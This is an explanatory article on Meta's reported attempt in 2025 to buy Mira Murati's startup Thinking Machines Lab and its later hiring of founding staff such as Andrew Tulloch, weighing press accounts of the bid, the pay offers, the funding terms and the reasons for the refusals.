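# Meta's failed bid to buy Thinking Machines Lab and its hiring of the startup's staff

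## The two companies in early 2025

In the spring of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, approached Mira Murati about buying her AI startup, Thinking Machines Lab, which was a few months old and had no product. He wanted its staff, most of whom Murati had hired away from OpenAI, the larger company that makes ChatGPT. Murati turned him down. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, then offered members of her staff very large sums to leave. They refused at first, but by April 2026 Business Insider counted seven members of the startup's founding team who had moved to Meta.

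### How Thinking Machines began

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, led the development of ChatGPT and became chief technology officer in 2022. She was interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman. She resigned in September 2024, saying that she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration" (Goldman, 2025, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*). Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left on the same day. By October the press was reporting that she was in talks to raise more than $100 million.

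People close to Murati said the startup had no clear product vision at that stage, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. She was mostly recruiting, primarily from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained the startup's appeal by saying, "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

Thinking Machines Lab made its name and staff public on 18 February 2025. In its statement of purpose, the company promised to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable", to build systems that work alongside people as well as autonomous ones, and to publish papers and code often. It also said it was building models at the frontier of what AI can do, which put it in competition with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) noted that Murati gave no date for a first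 product and no details of funding.

About 20 of the staff at launch came from OpenAI, though accounts differ. Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (2025) puts the share at roughly two-thirds of a team of about 30, Contrary Research gives 20 people, and Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab* counts 21 of the 29 people on the launch list. Goldman wrote "at least seven" of 29, but seven is only the number of former OpenAI staff her article names. The other staff came from Google DeepMind, the chatbot company Character.AI, the French lab Mistral and Meta.

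Six people held the title of co-founder, all of them with time at OpenAI behind them:

- Murati, the chief executive.
- John Schulman, the chief scientist. He had co-founded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT, then left in August 2024 for its rival Anthropic, where he stayed about five months.
- Zoph, the chief technology officer. At OpenAI he had worked on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.
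- Lilian Weng, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, who specialized in safety.
- Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, senior technical staff who had worked on the infrastructure for very large training runs and on systems for evaluating models.

The company's investor Lightspeed lists the same six, and gives Weng, Tulloch and Metz no title beyond "co-founder". Titles lower in the company seem to have varied little. Jacob Menick had co-led the pretraining of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models, yet The Org's *Jacob Menick* lists his title at Thinking Machines as "Member Of Technical Staff, Founding Team". AI labs give the title "member of technical staff" to researchers and engineers of very different seniority, so outsiders can learn little from it about who mattered most.

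The other half of Menick's title is harder to interpret because sources sometimes confuse co-founders with the founding team. Thinking Machines had six co-founders. A founding team member is any early employee, whether or not a co-founder, and the Weights & Biases author applies the phrase to all 29 people on the launch list. When three people left for OpenAI in January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described Zoph and Metz as "officially cofounders" and Sam Schoenholz as a member of the founding team. Contrary Research's profile correctly counts three of the six co-founders as gone by that month, including Tulloch, who had left earlier, but then describes the company as down to half of its "original founding team". Three people are about a tenth of a founding team of 29. Business Insider's seven departures to Meta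 cannot be a count of co-founders, since there were only six.

### The first funding round

A *valuation* is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. Two valuations were reported for Thinking Machines. The Financial Times reported on 20 June 2025 that the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Tech Chief Raises $2 Billion for New AI Startup*. In mid-July the company announced that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, a figure also reported in Reuters' *Mira Murati’s AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12 billion*. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) interpreted the difference as an increase and said the number had "since shot up".

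It almost certainly had not. Investors can state a valuation before their money goes in ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"), and the difference is the money itself. Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, specified that the $10 billion was the value "before the investment". Contrary Research calls the $12 billion post-money. The sum is then

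$10 billion (before) + $2 billion (new money) = $12 billion (after),

and the new investors held about a sixth of the company, $2 billion out of $12 billion.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, Accel and the trading firm Jane Street. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million. Kahn and Goldman describe it as the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial outside funding) in Silicon Valley's history. Thinking Machines had no revenue and had released nothing, so there was little to measure the $10 billion against except its staff. It comes to about $345 million for each of the 29 people on the launch list, though this is a crude figure.

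In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures, another venture firm, explained why investors might pay that much. He said that if the company failed, a giant such as Microsoft would still pay one or two billion dollars for the team in an acqui-hire, a deal with a startup whose main purpose is to obtain its people. Investors in startups usually hold a liquidation preference, meaning that when the company is sold they get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. By this reasoning, the investors risked little for a stake in what might become the next Google. But the preference pays out only when a buyer pays the company, so the investors get nothing if a buyer hires the researchers one at a time.

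### Who could refuse a sale

The terms of the round gave Murati unusual control. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (2025), which first reported the terms, drew on documents that prospective investors had received. Under those terms, Murati's vote on the board of directors would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. If four other directors had one vote each, she would have five and could outvote them all. Adding directors would not remove her majority, because her vote would grow with the board.

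In shareholder votes, the founding team's shares would also count 100 times as much as standard shares, Garfinkle wrote, citing the same outlet. At that ratio, if the team held only 1% of the shares and everyone else held standard ones, the team would still win a vote by 100 to 99. Murati would share this voting power with the rest of the founding team, including researchers whom Meta would later try to hire.

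Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that in 25 years of investing he had never seen such a board vote until another deal that same spring included one. Sands saw the clause as a way to stop investors, who gain board seats with each funding round, from eventually outnumbering the founders. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of having a board, since the other directors lose their say in major decisions such as "when to sell the company".

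These terms were on offer in the spring, before the round closed, and the final ones may have differed. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply. If the terms held, no investor on the board could have forced Murati to accept Zuckerberg's offer. The bid was largely a matter between her and Zuckerberg, who has similar control of Meta through shares with extra votes, although Garfinkle judged Murati's control to be tighter.

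The startup's legal form probably mattered less. Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, as eWeek reported at the launch. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects alongside shareholders' financial return. This gives them better legal protection than ordinary directors have if they reject a lucrative offer. But it does not oblige them to reject one, and someone who can outvote the whole board needs that protection less.

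### Meta after Llama 4

Meta had money and data centers, but its latest language model had disappointed. Since 2023 it had released its Llama language models as open-weight, meaning anyone could download their trained parameters and run them. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception. In June Bloomberg News reported that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was also unhappy with it and had staff working overtime. Meta was also developing Behemoth, a much larger model intended to surpass the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the company's leaders had doubts about its capabilities and postponed its release.

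Zuckerberg responded by taking charge of the recruiting himself. He hosted researchers at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and wrote to others directly. One of them thought the message was a hoax and didn't reply for days. The New York Times later reported offers of $1 million to $100 million to staff at OpenAI and Google. Money was not enough for some researchers, who doubted the quality of Meta's AI work, could not tell how the next reorganization would turn out, or saw a conflict between Zuckerberg's strategy and the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

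Zuckerberg also needed someone to run the effort. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" in an internal memo, according to The Next Web (2026). On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven new hires. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, took charge of AI products. The division absorbed Meta's existing AI groups, including the research lab FAIR, and added TBD Lab, a team run directly by Wang that would build the next generation of language models.

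### What an offer of pay consists of

The figures in stories about Meta's recruiting are nearly always totals for a *pay package*, which combines salary, bonuses and shares promised over several years. Shares usually make up most of the total, so its final value depends on the share price and on whether the employee meets the conditions. For example, a hypothetical four-year package of $100 million might include $80 million in shares at today's price. The package would be worth $60 million if the share price halved and stayed there, or $180 million if it doubled.

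*Vesting* is the schedule by which promised shares become the employee's own. Anyone who leaves early normally loses the shares that have not yet vested. On a common startup schedule, shares vest over four years, with none vesting in the first year. Someone who joined on those terms at the launch in February 2025 would keep no shares if they left that autumn and half if they left after two years. To hire such a person, a rival has to offer more than their unvested shares are worth, which could be a very large sum for early staff of a company worth $12 billion.

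It was also uncertain, which gave Meta the advantage. Kahn and Goldman point out that the new labs could offer founding teams equity that might one day be worth billions, but could not give many people the cash that the established companies were paying. Meta's shares trade on the stock market, and Meta and Google had also offered AI researchers faster vesting, so that some could sell their shares within months. Shares in Thinking Machines had no public market, so to get the full price for them, an employee had to wait for a stock-market listing or for someone to buy the company, and in the spring of 2025 Murati could refuse a purchase.

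## Meta's attempt to buy Thinking Machines

Alex Heath first reported the talks in The Verge on 20 June 2025. According to Heath, Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines and two other AI companies, Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence. None of the talks led to a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy. The same day, Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025) repeated the headline and linked to Heath's story without adding any reporting.

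The Wall Street Journal published a blunter account six weeks later, on 1 August. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg had reached out to Murati "a few months ago" and "offered to buy her fledgling startup". She said no, and he began approaching her employees instead. In the same article, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines.

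### Whether there was an offer

Only Zuckerberg, Murati and the people they told or brought in to advise could know for certain what he proposed. Heath's sources were unnamed. Jin and Hagey cite "people familiar with the matter" for the details of a pay offer to co-founder Andrew Tulloch, but they give no source for the sentence about buying the company. A reader can't tell whether that claim came from Murati's side, from Meta's or from an investor who had heard about it secondhand. Stone spoke under his own name, but for a company with an obvious reason to play down a refusal. The reporters paraphrased him on this point, so his exact words are not on record.

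The two news reports could both be accurate. A formal offer to buy a company is usually a written document, such as a letter of intent, that sets out the price, form of payment and conditions. Before drafting one, the buyer normally asks whether the owner would sell, and may mention a figure. If Zuckerberg asked and Murati declined, one reporter could fairly write that he offered to buy the company, and another that the talks never reached a formal offer.

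The Journal's coverage of Safe Superintelligence, another of the three companies in Heath's story, supports this reading. Jin and Hagey also wrote that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had "rebuffed an offer from Zuckerberg" to buy the company. The two outlets therefore differ in the same way about two companies, most likely because the Journal's reporters used "offer" more loosely than Heath did, and not because one outlet was misinformed twice.

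Heath kept to his version in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* (2026), published in Sources, the newsletter he now writes. He said that Zuckerberg had approached Murati about buying the startup earlier in 2025 and that, according to his sources, the talks "didn't get far". This is consistent with both the Journal's account and his own.

Stone's statement is compatible with both because it concerned the present. Meta could truthfully say in August that it was not interested in a company it had tried to buy in the spring, particularly after the owner had refused. Oneindia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1.5 Billion Offer Rejected by Mira Murati’s AI Cofounder* says Stone denied that Meta ever tried to acquire the startup, and Pavithran's *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*, in Gulf News, says much the same. Both were retelling the Journal's article, in which Stone does not deny that Meta tried.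 People sometimes quote his phrase "inaccurate and ridiculous" as if it covered the whole story, but it referred to the description of Tulloch's pay offer.

The one remaining difference is that Murati simply refused in the Journal's account, while Heath described disagreements over price and strategy. Such disagreements suggest that the two sides talked long enough to find out where they differed. But Heath's explanation covered three companies, and price may have been the obstacle at one and strategy at another. There is good evidence that Zuckerberg proposed a purchase and that Murati did not agree to one, but how far they got into terms is unknown.

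### Before or after the $12 billion valuation

No published account dates Meta's approach, but the reports all fit a refusal in late spring. Heath described the talks as over by 20 June. "A few months" before 1 August points to April or May, or to early June at the latest. Jin and Hagey also say that Meta first approached Murati's staff in the weeks after her refusal, and that Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in June, sent Tulloch repeated messages.

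Murati was raising money in the same weeks. On 10 April, Business Insider reported, citing anonymous sources, that she had doubled her target to $2 billion. The report warned that details could change. It gave no valuation, as Fortune's *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (2025) noted the next morning. SiliconANGLE says talks with investors began in April at a valuation of around $10 billion. On 20 June, the day of Heath's story, the Financial Times described the round as recently closed, according to PYMNTS. The company confirmed the round on 15 July.

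Murati therefore refused Zuckerberg before the $12 billion valuation became public, and probably before the funding round closed, though no source confirms the latter. Articles that describe her as running a $12 billion company when she turned Meta down get the order wrong. The error matters little, because the $12 billion included the new money and investors had been discussing $10 billion since the spring. Unless Zuckerberg called in the first weeks after the launch, Murati would have known roughly what investors thought her company was worth when she answered him.

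The overlap may also have helped Murati. A founder negotiating with investors can tell them that a large company wants to buy the startup, and can tell that company what the investors are willing to pay. None of the reports suggests that she did either.

### The $1 billion price

Many later articles give a price for Zuckerberg's bid. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts it at "roughly $1 billion" and calls the figure "reported" without saying who reported it. Other articles usually attribute the figure to the Wall Street Journal. TelecomLive's *Angry at Mira Murati for refusing Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* and Oneindia both cite the Journal for a $1 billion offer to acquire the startup.

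The Journal's article gives no purchase price. The "$1 Billion Job Offer" in its headline is the pay package that Zuckerberg offered to Tulloch. The figure was also a sum for one person when it first circulated. Wired had already reported a pay offer of that size, and on 31 July, the day before the Journal's article, Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg's billion-dollar AI bids fail to lure talent* (2025) repeated the claim that one researcher at the startup had been promised $1 billion over several years.

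Within days, articles were describing the $1 billion as a price for the company. Bizz Buzz's *Mira Murati Rejected $1 Billion from Meta* (2025), dated 6 August, refers to "Meta’s $1 billion acquisition offer" and is the earliest dated article of these to make the claim. Pavithran's article mentions a "failed $1 billion acquisition attempt" without giving a source. It is undated but treats the Journal's story as fresh news.

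It is easy to see how the mistake arose from the Journal's article. The headline mentions a billion-dollar offer and a refusal, but the first paragraph describes a different offer, to buy the company, and the second opens with Murati's refusal of it. The $1 billion offer to Tulloch appears only in the third. Anyone who combined the headline with the opening sentences would conclude that Murati had turned down $1 billion for her company. TelecomLive's article seems to mix up the two offers. Its headline says Murati refused a "job offer" of $1 billion, while the text says she refused to sell her company for that sum. StartupTalky's *Mira Murati Says No To $1 Billion Offer* says the money was offered to Murati herself, with a further $1.5 billion for Tulloch.

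Other articles give other prices. In *Aussie tech ‘genius’ Andrew Tulloch reportedly rejects billion-dollar deal*, Evensen also cites the Journal, but she describes the $1.5 billion that Tulloch's pay package might have been worth as a bid for Thinking Machines, which Tulloch, not Murati, turned down. BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers*, written in the week of Meta's July results and drawing on Wired, says Zuckerberg tried to buy the startup in a "multibillion deal" like the one for Scale AI. That wording looks like a guess based on the Scale deal, which valued the whole company at about $29 billion. If a real figure had leaked, these articles should agree on it, but their figures range from $1 billion to many times that.

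By October a vaguer version of the claim had appeared in Fortune, a better-known publication. In *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame*, Smith (2025) wrote of "reported billion-dollar offers to acquire her company and poach her talent", without separating offers for the company from offers to its staff. According to a note under the article, Fortune used generative AI for an initial draft and an editor verified the facts. When Reuters reported Tulloch's move to Meta that month, it correctly summarized the Journal's account of the bid and gave no price.

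The Next Web's article, published another six months later, says that "multiple outlets" had called Meta's recruiting a "full-scale raid". That phrase also comes from the Journal's article. Repetition has made both the phrase and the price look better supported than they are. The reporters with their own sources on the talks, Heath and the two from the Journal, never gave a figure, and none of the outlets that print $1 billion cites anything that supports it.

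### Whether $1 billion is plausible

The $1 billion figure has no source, though it could still be right. If Zuckerberg made his approach while investors were discussing a $10 billion valuation, a $1 billion bid would have been a tenth of that.

A $1 billion bid would have made no sense after the round closed. Thinking Machines then had about $2 billion in new cash, twice what the buyer would have paid. The founders would also have had no reason to accept. If the investors held the usual liquidation preference, they would have taken the whole $1 billion and still lost half their money, and Murati and her staff would have received nothing for their shares.

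A $1 billion bid looks least odd if Meta made it very early. Murati doubled her fundraising target to $2 billion in April, so she had presumably been seeking $1 billion before that. She meant to raise that money by selling only part of the company. If investors had taken a quarter of it for $1 billion, the whole would have been worth $4 billion. Zuckerberg may have opened low, and Heath did report disagreements over price. A $1 billion bid is possible, but it would have been strange from a company that paid fourteen times as much for a minority stake in Scale AI.

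The price matters because writers have based arguments on it. The Next Web ends its article by saying that Meta was willing to spend more on the startup's people individually "than it offered to buy the entire company". Tulloch's package alone would exceed a bid of $1 billion if it paid out in full, but the claim would almost certainly be false if Meta bid $10 billion or more. Nobody outside the talks knows the size of the bid, so the comparison is unsupported.

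The price also affects how to interpret Murati's refusal. Almost any founder would turn down $1 billion for a company that investors value at $10 billion, but turning down $15 billion would be strong evidence that she did not want to sell to Meta, or perhaps to anyone.

### Whether Meta tried again in late 2025

In January 2026 the New York Times also reported that Meta and Thinking Machines had discussed a sale. By then the startup was in a weaker position than it had been in the spring, so Zuckerberg might have come back with a second proposal.

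A second attempt would have made some sense, because a company that is having trouble finding investors has more reason to listen to a buyer. According to Sources, people close to Thinking Machines said it had spent the last couple of months struggling to raise a new round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and lacked a clear product or business strategy. Tulloch had also left for Meta in October.

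But Heath, who clearly had sources inside the startup that month, mentions only one approach. He dates it to "earlier in 2025" and mentions it in a parenthesis, as an old episode relevant to Tulloch's departure. If Meta had resumed talks a few weeks before, it would have been odd to leave that out of an article about the startup's troubles. The Next Web, writing in April 2026, also describes a single bid and places it before Meta began hiring the staff. Neither account rules out a second round of talks, but two independent newsrooms reported the spring approach, and these later accounts add no support for another. The Times's report alone is not enough to establish a second bid.

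### Why Murati could refuse, and what is known of her reasons

Zuckerberg had no practical way to buy the company without the agreement of Murati, who was to control the board under the terms of the funding round. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, written after the round closed, describes her as already having that control. If she turned Meta down before the round closed, the new voting terms may not yet have applied, but the investors who might have pressed her to sell had not yet invested either.

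Even if Meta had been able to outvote Murati and buy Thinking Machines against her wishes, many of the researchers it wanted might have left with her. Most of the early staff had followed her from OpenAI, and Jin and Hagey describe staff at several AI labs as unusually loyal to their leaders.

Murati also did not need Meta's money, because in the spring and summer of 2025 she had investors willing to fund her company as an independent business. The $2 billion round came to about $40 million for each of the roughly 50 people who worked there by the summer. Training large models can use up such a sum quickly, however, and the fundraising trouble that Heath described came only about half a year after the round was announced.

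This explains how she could refuse, but her reasons are much less clear because none of these reports quotes her on the subject. The closest thing to a private comment is a Slack message she sent to her staff that summer, after Meta had tried to hire several of them and all had declined. Stephanie Palazzolo's profile of Murati for The Information cites two people who saw it. Murati shared a flattering news report about Meta's failed recruiting and added that there was no reason to gloat, because the good press was a distraction and the company had not yet built a product. The message suggests that she was thinking about the work ahead, but it concerns the job offers and doesn't explain why she rejected a sale.

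Others have suggested reasons for Murati's refusal. Smith credits the refusals to her leadership and her team's belief in the company's mission, and quotes her statement when she announced the funding that AI should be "distributed as widely and equitably as possible". She was describing the company's aims, not her dealings with Zuckerberg. Jin and Hagey give reasons why researchers at OpenAI turned Meta down, such as reluctance to see their research go into a product driven by advertising. Murati may have felt the same way, or she may equally have thought that the price was too low or that a company a few months old would be worth far more later.

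TelecomLive and StartupTalky both call Zuckerberg "angry" in their headlines and present the recruiting that followed as a reaction to being refused. The Journal's article, which TelecomLive cites, says that he turned to the staff after Murati said no, but it does not mention anger. He hardly needed to be angry to do that, since he had wanted the researchers from the start and could still make offers to them one at a time.

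## The pay offers of summer 2025 and the hiring of Andrew Tulloch

On 29 July 2025 Kylie Robison reported in Wired that Zuckerberg had approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines, and that nobody had accepted an offer. One offer was worth more than $1 billion over several years, and the others ranged from $200 million to $500 million over four years.

Three days later Jin and Hagey named Andrew Tulloch, one of the startup's six co-founders, as Zuckerberg's main target. They described a billion-dollar package that could have paid him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. Tulloch refused, and none of his colleagues left either.

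The evidence for the largest offer is fairly good. Jin and Hagey attribute its terms to people familiar with the matter and give details that Wired did not have, so they did more than repeat Wired's story, though both outlets may have talked to the same people. They also say that Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen employees, but they give no source for that number and credit Wired with reporting some of the details first. The range of $200 million to $500 million comes only from Wired's unnamed sources.

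### Meta's replies

Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed both stories. He told Wired that Meta had made offers to only a handful of people at the startup, that one of these was sizeable, and that the details were wrong. He told the Journal that its description of Tulloch's offer was "inaccurate and ridiculous" and that any pay package depends on the share price rising. He did not say which details were wrong or give a figure of his own.

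Stone's and the reporters' counts may both be right, since Zuckerberg could have approached more than a dozen employees and then made offers to four or five.

Wired's sources and Stone do disagree about the smaller offers. Stone said only one offer was sizeable, but $200 million seems sizeable even by Meta's standards. Either Wired's sources exaggerated these offers or Stone played them down. The sources had a motive because refusing a larger sum looks more impressive, and Stone had one because Meta's thousands of other engineers might wonder why nobody had offered them $200 million.

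In *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called Stone's reply to Wired a "weak attempt at a non-denial". He wrote that the offers of course came with milestones and took years to pay out, but were still just as incredible. He has a point, since Stone had confirmed the central fact, that Meta made somebody at Thinking Machines an unusually large offer.

But the conditions could greatly change the value of the offer. A company can give an employee shares, which keep their value if the price stays flat, or stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at today's price and are worth something only if the price rises. The table compares the two for a hypothetical employee, leaving out salary and bonuses.

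| Meta's share price | $1 billion of shares | Options on $1 billion of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $500 million | Nothing |
| Stays the same | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Rises by half | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

Taken literally, Stone's remark about a rising share price describes options, or shares that the employee receives only if the price reaches a target. With either, Tulloch might have earned little beyond salary and bonuses if the share price didn't rise. Stone may have meant only that the $1.5 billion assumed a rise, which Jin and Hagey had already said. They paraphrased this part of his reply, so the wording doesn't show which he meant.

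### The offers as yearly pay

The reported totals cover different numbers of years, so yearly averages are easier to compare:

- Tulloch's offer at its maximum: $1.5 billion ÷ 6 years = $250 million a year.
- The largest of the other offers: $500 million ÷ 4 years = $125 million a year.
- The smallest: $200 million ÷ 4 years = $50 million a year.

Tulloch's offer stood out less from the others than the headlines suggested. The $250 million a year is an upper limit, based on the best outcome for both bonuses and shares and on a term of six years, though the package was to run for "at least" six. Over eight years, the same total would average less than $190 million a year. A payout of $1 billion over six years comes to about $167 million a year, a third more than the top of Wired's range for his colleagues.

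The smaller offers could also have cost Meta more in total than Tulloch's. If a dozen people had each accepted between $200 million and $500 million, Meta would have owed them $2.4 billion to $6 billion over four years. Adding Tulloch's $1.5 billion brings the total to at most $7.5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion at which investors valued the startup, excluding the money they put in. A buyer paying that price would also have needed to offer the researchers something to stay. Hiring the researchers one at a time, if they would come, could therefore have cost less than buying the company.

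### Comparing an offer with a stake in the startup

The staff who refused already owned, or were on the way to owning, part of Thinking Machines. The size of their stakes is not public. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a researcher held 0.5% of the company:

- At the $12 billion valuation of July 2025, the stake would be worth 0.005 × $12 billion = $60 million.
- At $50 billion, the valuation the startup was reportedly seeking around the end of 2025, it would be worth $250 million.

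The second figure ignores dilution. When a company sells new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller fraction of it. If Thinking Machines raised $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion including the new money, the new investors would own 10%. The researcher's 0.5% stake would shrink to 0.45%, worth $225 million.

Even $250 million is only slightly more than the smallest offer in Wired's story. At the July valuation, a researcher needed about 1.7% of the company to match $200 million and about 8.3% to match $1 billion. A co-founder might have owned that much, but most of the staff could not have, since 50 people with 1.7% each would own 85% of the company, and investors had just bought a sixth of it.

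The two kinds of wealth also carry very different risks. Meta's shares could lose half their value, but Meta is a large and profitable business. An employee can also sell vested shares on any trading day and put the money somewhere safer. Shares in a startup with no product can easily become worthless. Even if someone buys the company, employees' shares may be worth nothing because investors are usually repaid first.

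In return, the startup's shares had much more room to grow. Anthropic was an obvious precedent, since former OpenAI employees had started it about five years before and Jin and Hagey gave its value as $170 billion. At that valuation, a 0.5% stake would be worth $850 million before dilution. Imagine that Thinking Machines would either get there or fail completely. The stake would then match a certain $200 million, on average, if the chance of success was

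$200 million ÷ $850 million ≈ 24%.

If the best the researcher could hope for was $50 billion, the chance of success would have to be 80%. Someone with a small stake needed to be very optimistic about the startup to refuse Meta on financial grounds. This comparison slightly understates the case for staying, because Meta's $200 million was not certain either and refusing it was not final. A researcher who turned Meta down in July could see how the startup's first product did and talk to Meta again later. Meta might lose interest in the meantime, but it was clearly short of the people it wanted.

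### Why they refused

There is little reporting on why people stayed at Thinking Machines. Jin and Hagey emphasize loyalty to Murati. She had a reputation at OpenAI for emotional intelligence and a lack of ego, and she ran the startup with a flat hierarchy modeled partly on Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. This explanation is plausible, but it is the reporters' own. They quote nobody at the startup on why staff turned Meta down, and they do not say that anyone who refused gave them this reason.

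They are more specific about OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told them that the researchers who turned Meta down there

- thought OpenAI was the closest to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than a human at most tasks;
- wanted to work at a smaller company than Meta;
- did not want their research to go into a product driven mainly by advertising.

Siegler treated the two groups as one. He quoted this passage about OpenAI to explain why people, including Tulloch, kept refusing Zuckerberg, and summed up their reasons as belief in their current company and not wanting to work at Meta. The first reason in the passage could hardly have applied at Thinking Machines, where most of the early staff had just left OpenAI. The preference for a small company would apply even more strongly at a startup of 50 people. The dislike of advertising might have applied too, but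 it was probably not decisive for Tulloch, who had spent most of his career at Facebook.

The loyalty of the staff may also look more exceptional than it was. Meta had contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least ten, according to Jin and Hagey, so roughly one in ten of those it contacted came. If each of 13 people at Thinking Machines had had the same one-in-ten chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance of all 13 refusing would have been

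0.9¹³ ≈ 25%.

Even if Murati's staff were no more loyal than OpenAI's, there would be about a one-in-four chance that everyone who received an offer would refuse. This estimate is rough. Colleagues at a small company talk to each other, so their decisions were not independent, and if Wired's figures are right, the offers at Thinking Machines were unusually large, which makes the refusals more impressive. Still, a dozen decisions over a few weeks could not show that the staff would keep turning down Meta's offers.

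Meta's hires from Anthropic suggested that former Meta employees might be the easiest to persuade. By August it had hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, and both had previously worked at Meta for several years. People who have already worked at a company know its managers and systems, so a recruiter has fewer doubts to overcome. Tulloch was also a former employee, and he had been at Meta longer than most.

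### Tulloch before Thinking Machines

Tulloch grew up in Perth, Australia. He had the highest grades of any science student at the University of Sydney. He worked on machine learning at Facebook for 18 months, left for graduate school at Cambridge and then joined Facebook's AI research group in California. He rose to distinguished engineer, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Mike Vernal, a former Facebook executive who overlapped with him, told Jin and Hagey that Tulloch had a reputation as "an extreme genius".

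OpenAI first tried to hire Tulloch in 2016, when it was a few months old. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and would probably try to negotiate. OpenAI was then offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, so its standard terms would have cut his pay by $500,000 a year. "Andrew is very close to saying yes," Brockman wrote on 21 February, but Tulloch was worried about the size of the pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook.

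Tulloch finally joined OpenAI in 2023, after about 11 years at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. By then ChatGPT was a success and OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that, according to his personal website, he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3, three of OpenAI's main models. He then left to found Thinking Machines with Murati and the others.

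Siegler thought this history made Tulloch's refusal in August 2025 worse for Meta. Money had apparently kept him at Facebook in 2016, but he would not return for a billion dollars. At its maximum, the new offer would have paid him each year about 300 times his reported 2016 pay. Siegler wrote that probably nothing would ever be "more damning" about Meta than how many people it could not pay to join.

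The 2016 episode might instead suggest that Tulloch's refusal of Meta was not final. He came close to accepting OpenAI's offer that year, but he worried about the terms and stayed where he was. He joined OpenAI seven years later, when its prospects were much better.

### The move to Meta in October 2025

About ten weeks later, on a Friday in October 2025, Tulloch told his colleagues he was leaving for Meta, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. The Wall Street Journal reported the news the next day, and a Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed his departure, saying he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Meta did not respond to questions from Reuters, Shah wrote.

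The startup's spokesperson said Tulloch had left for "personal reasons", and none of the reports of the move quotes Tulloch himself. Companies tend to use that phrase when they do not want to explain a departure or have promised not to. It could refer to his private life, a disagreement at the startup or a better offer.

The timing of Tulloch's departure reveals little about why he left. The Decoder notes that the startup had recently released its first product, a service for further training existing AI models. Tulloch may have wanted to see it finished before he left, he may have been disappointed with it, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

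Tulloch left so early that he would have lost all his shares under the common startup schedule, which vests nothing in the first year. His actual terms are not known, and founders sometimes negotiate better ones or start vesting before their company announces its plans. But if he did give up a large stake, he had a strong argument for asking Meta to replace it.

Tulloch's pay package at Meta has never become public. The $1.5 billion was the reported maximum of the summer offer he refused, and it depended on an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. There is no evidence that he ever received such a sum or that Meta promised it to him again. Meta may have repeated the summer offer, offered less because he had now decided to leave, or offered a lower maximum with more of it guaranteed, so that his pay depended less on the share price.

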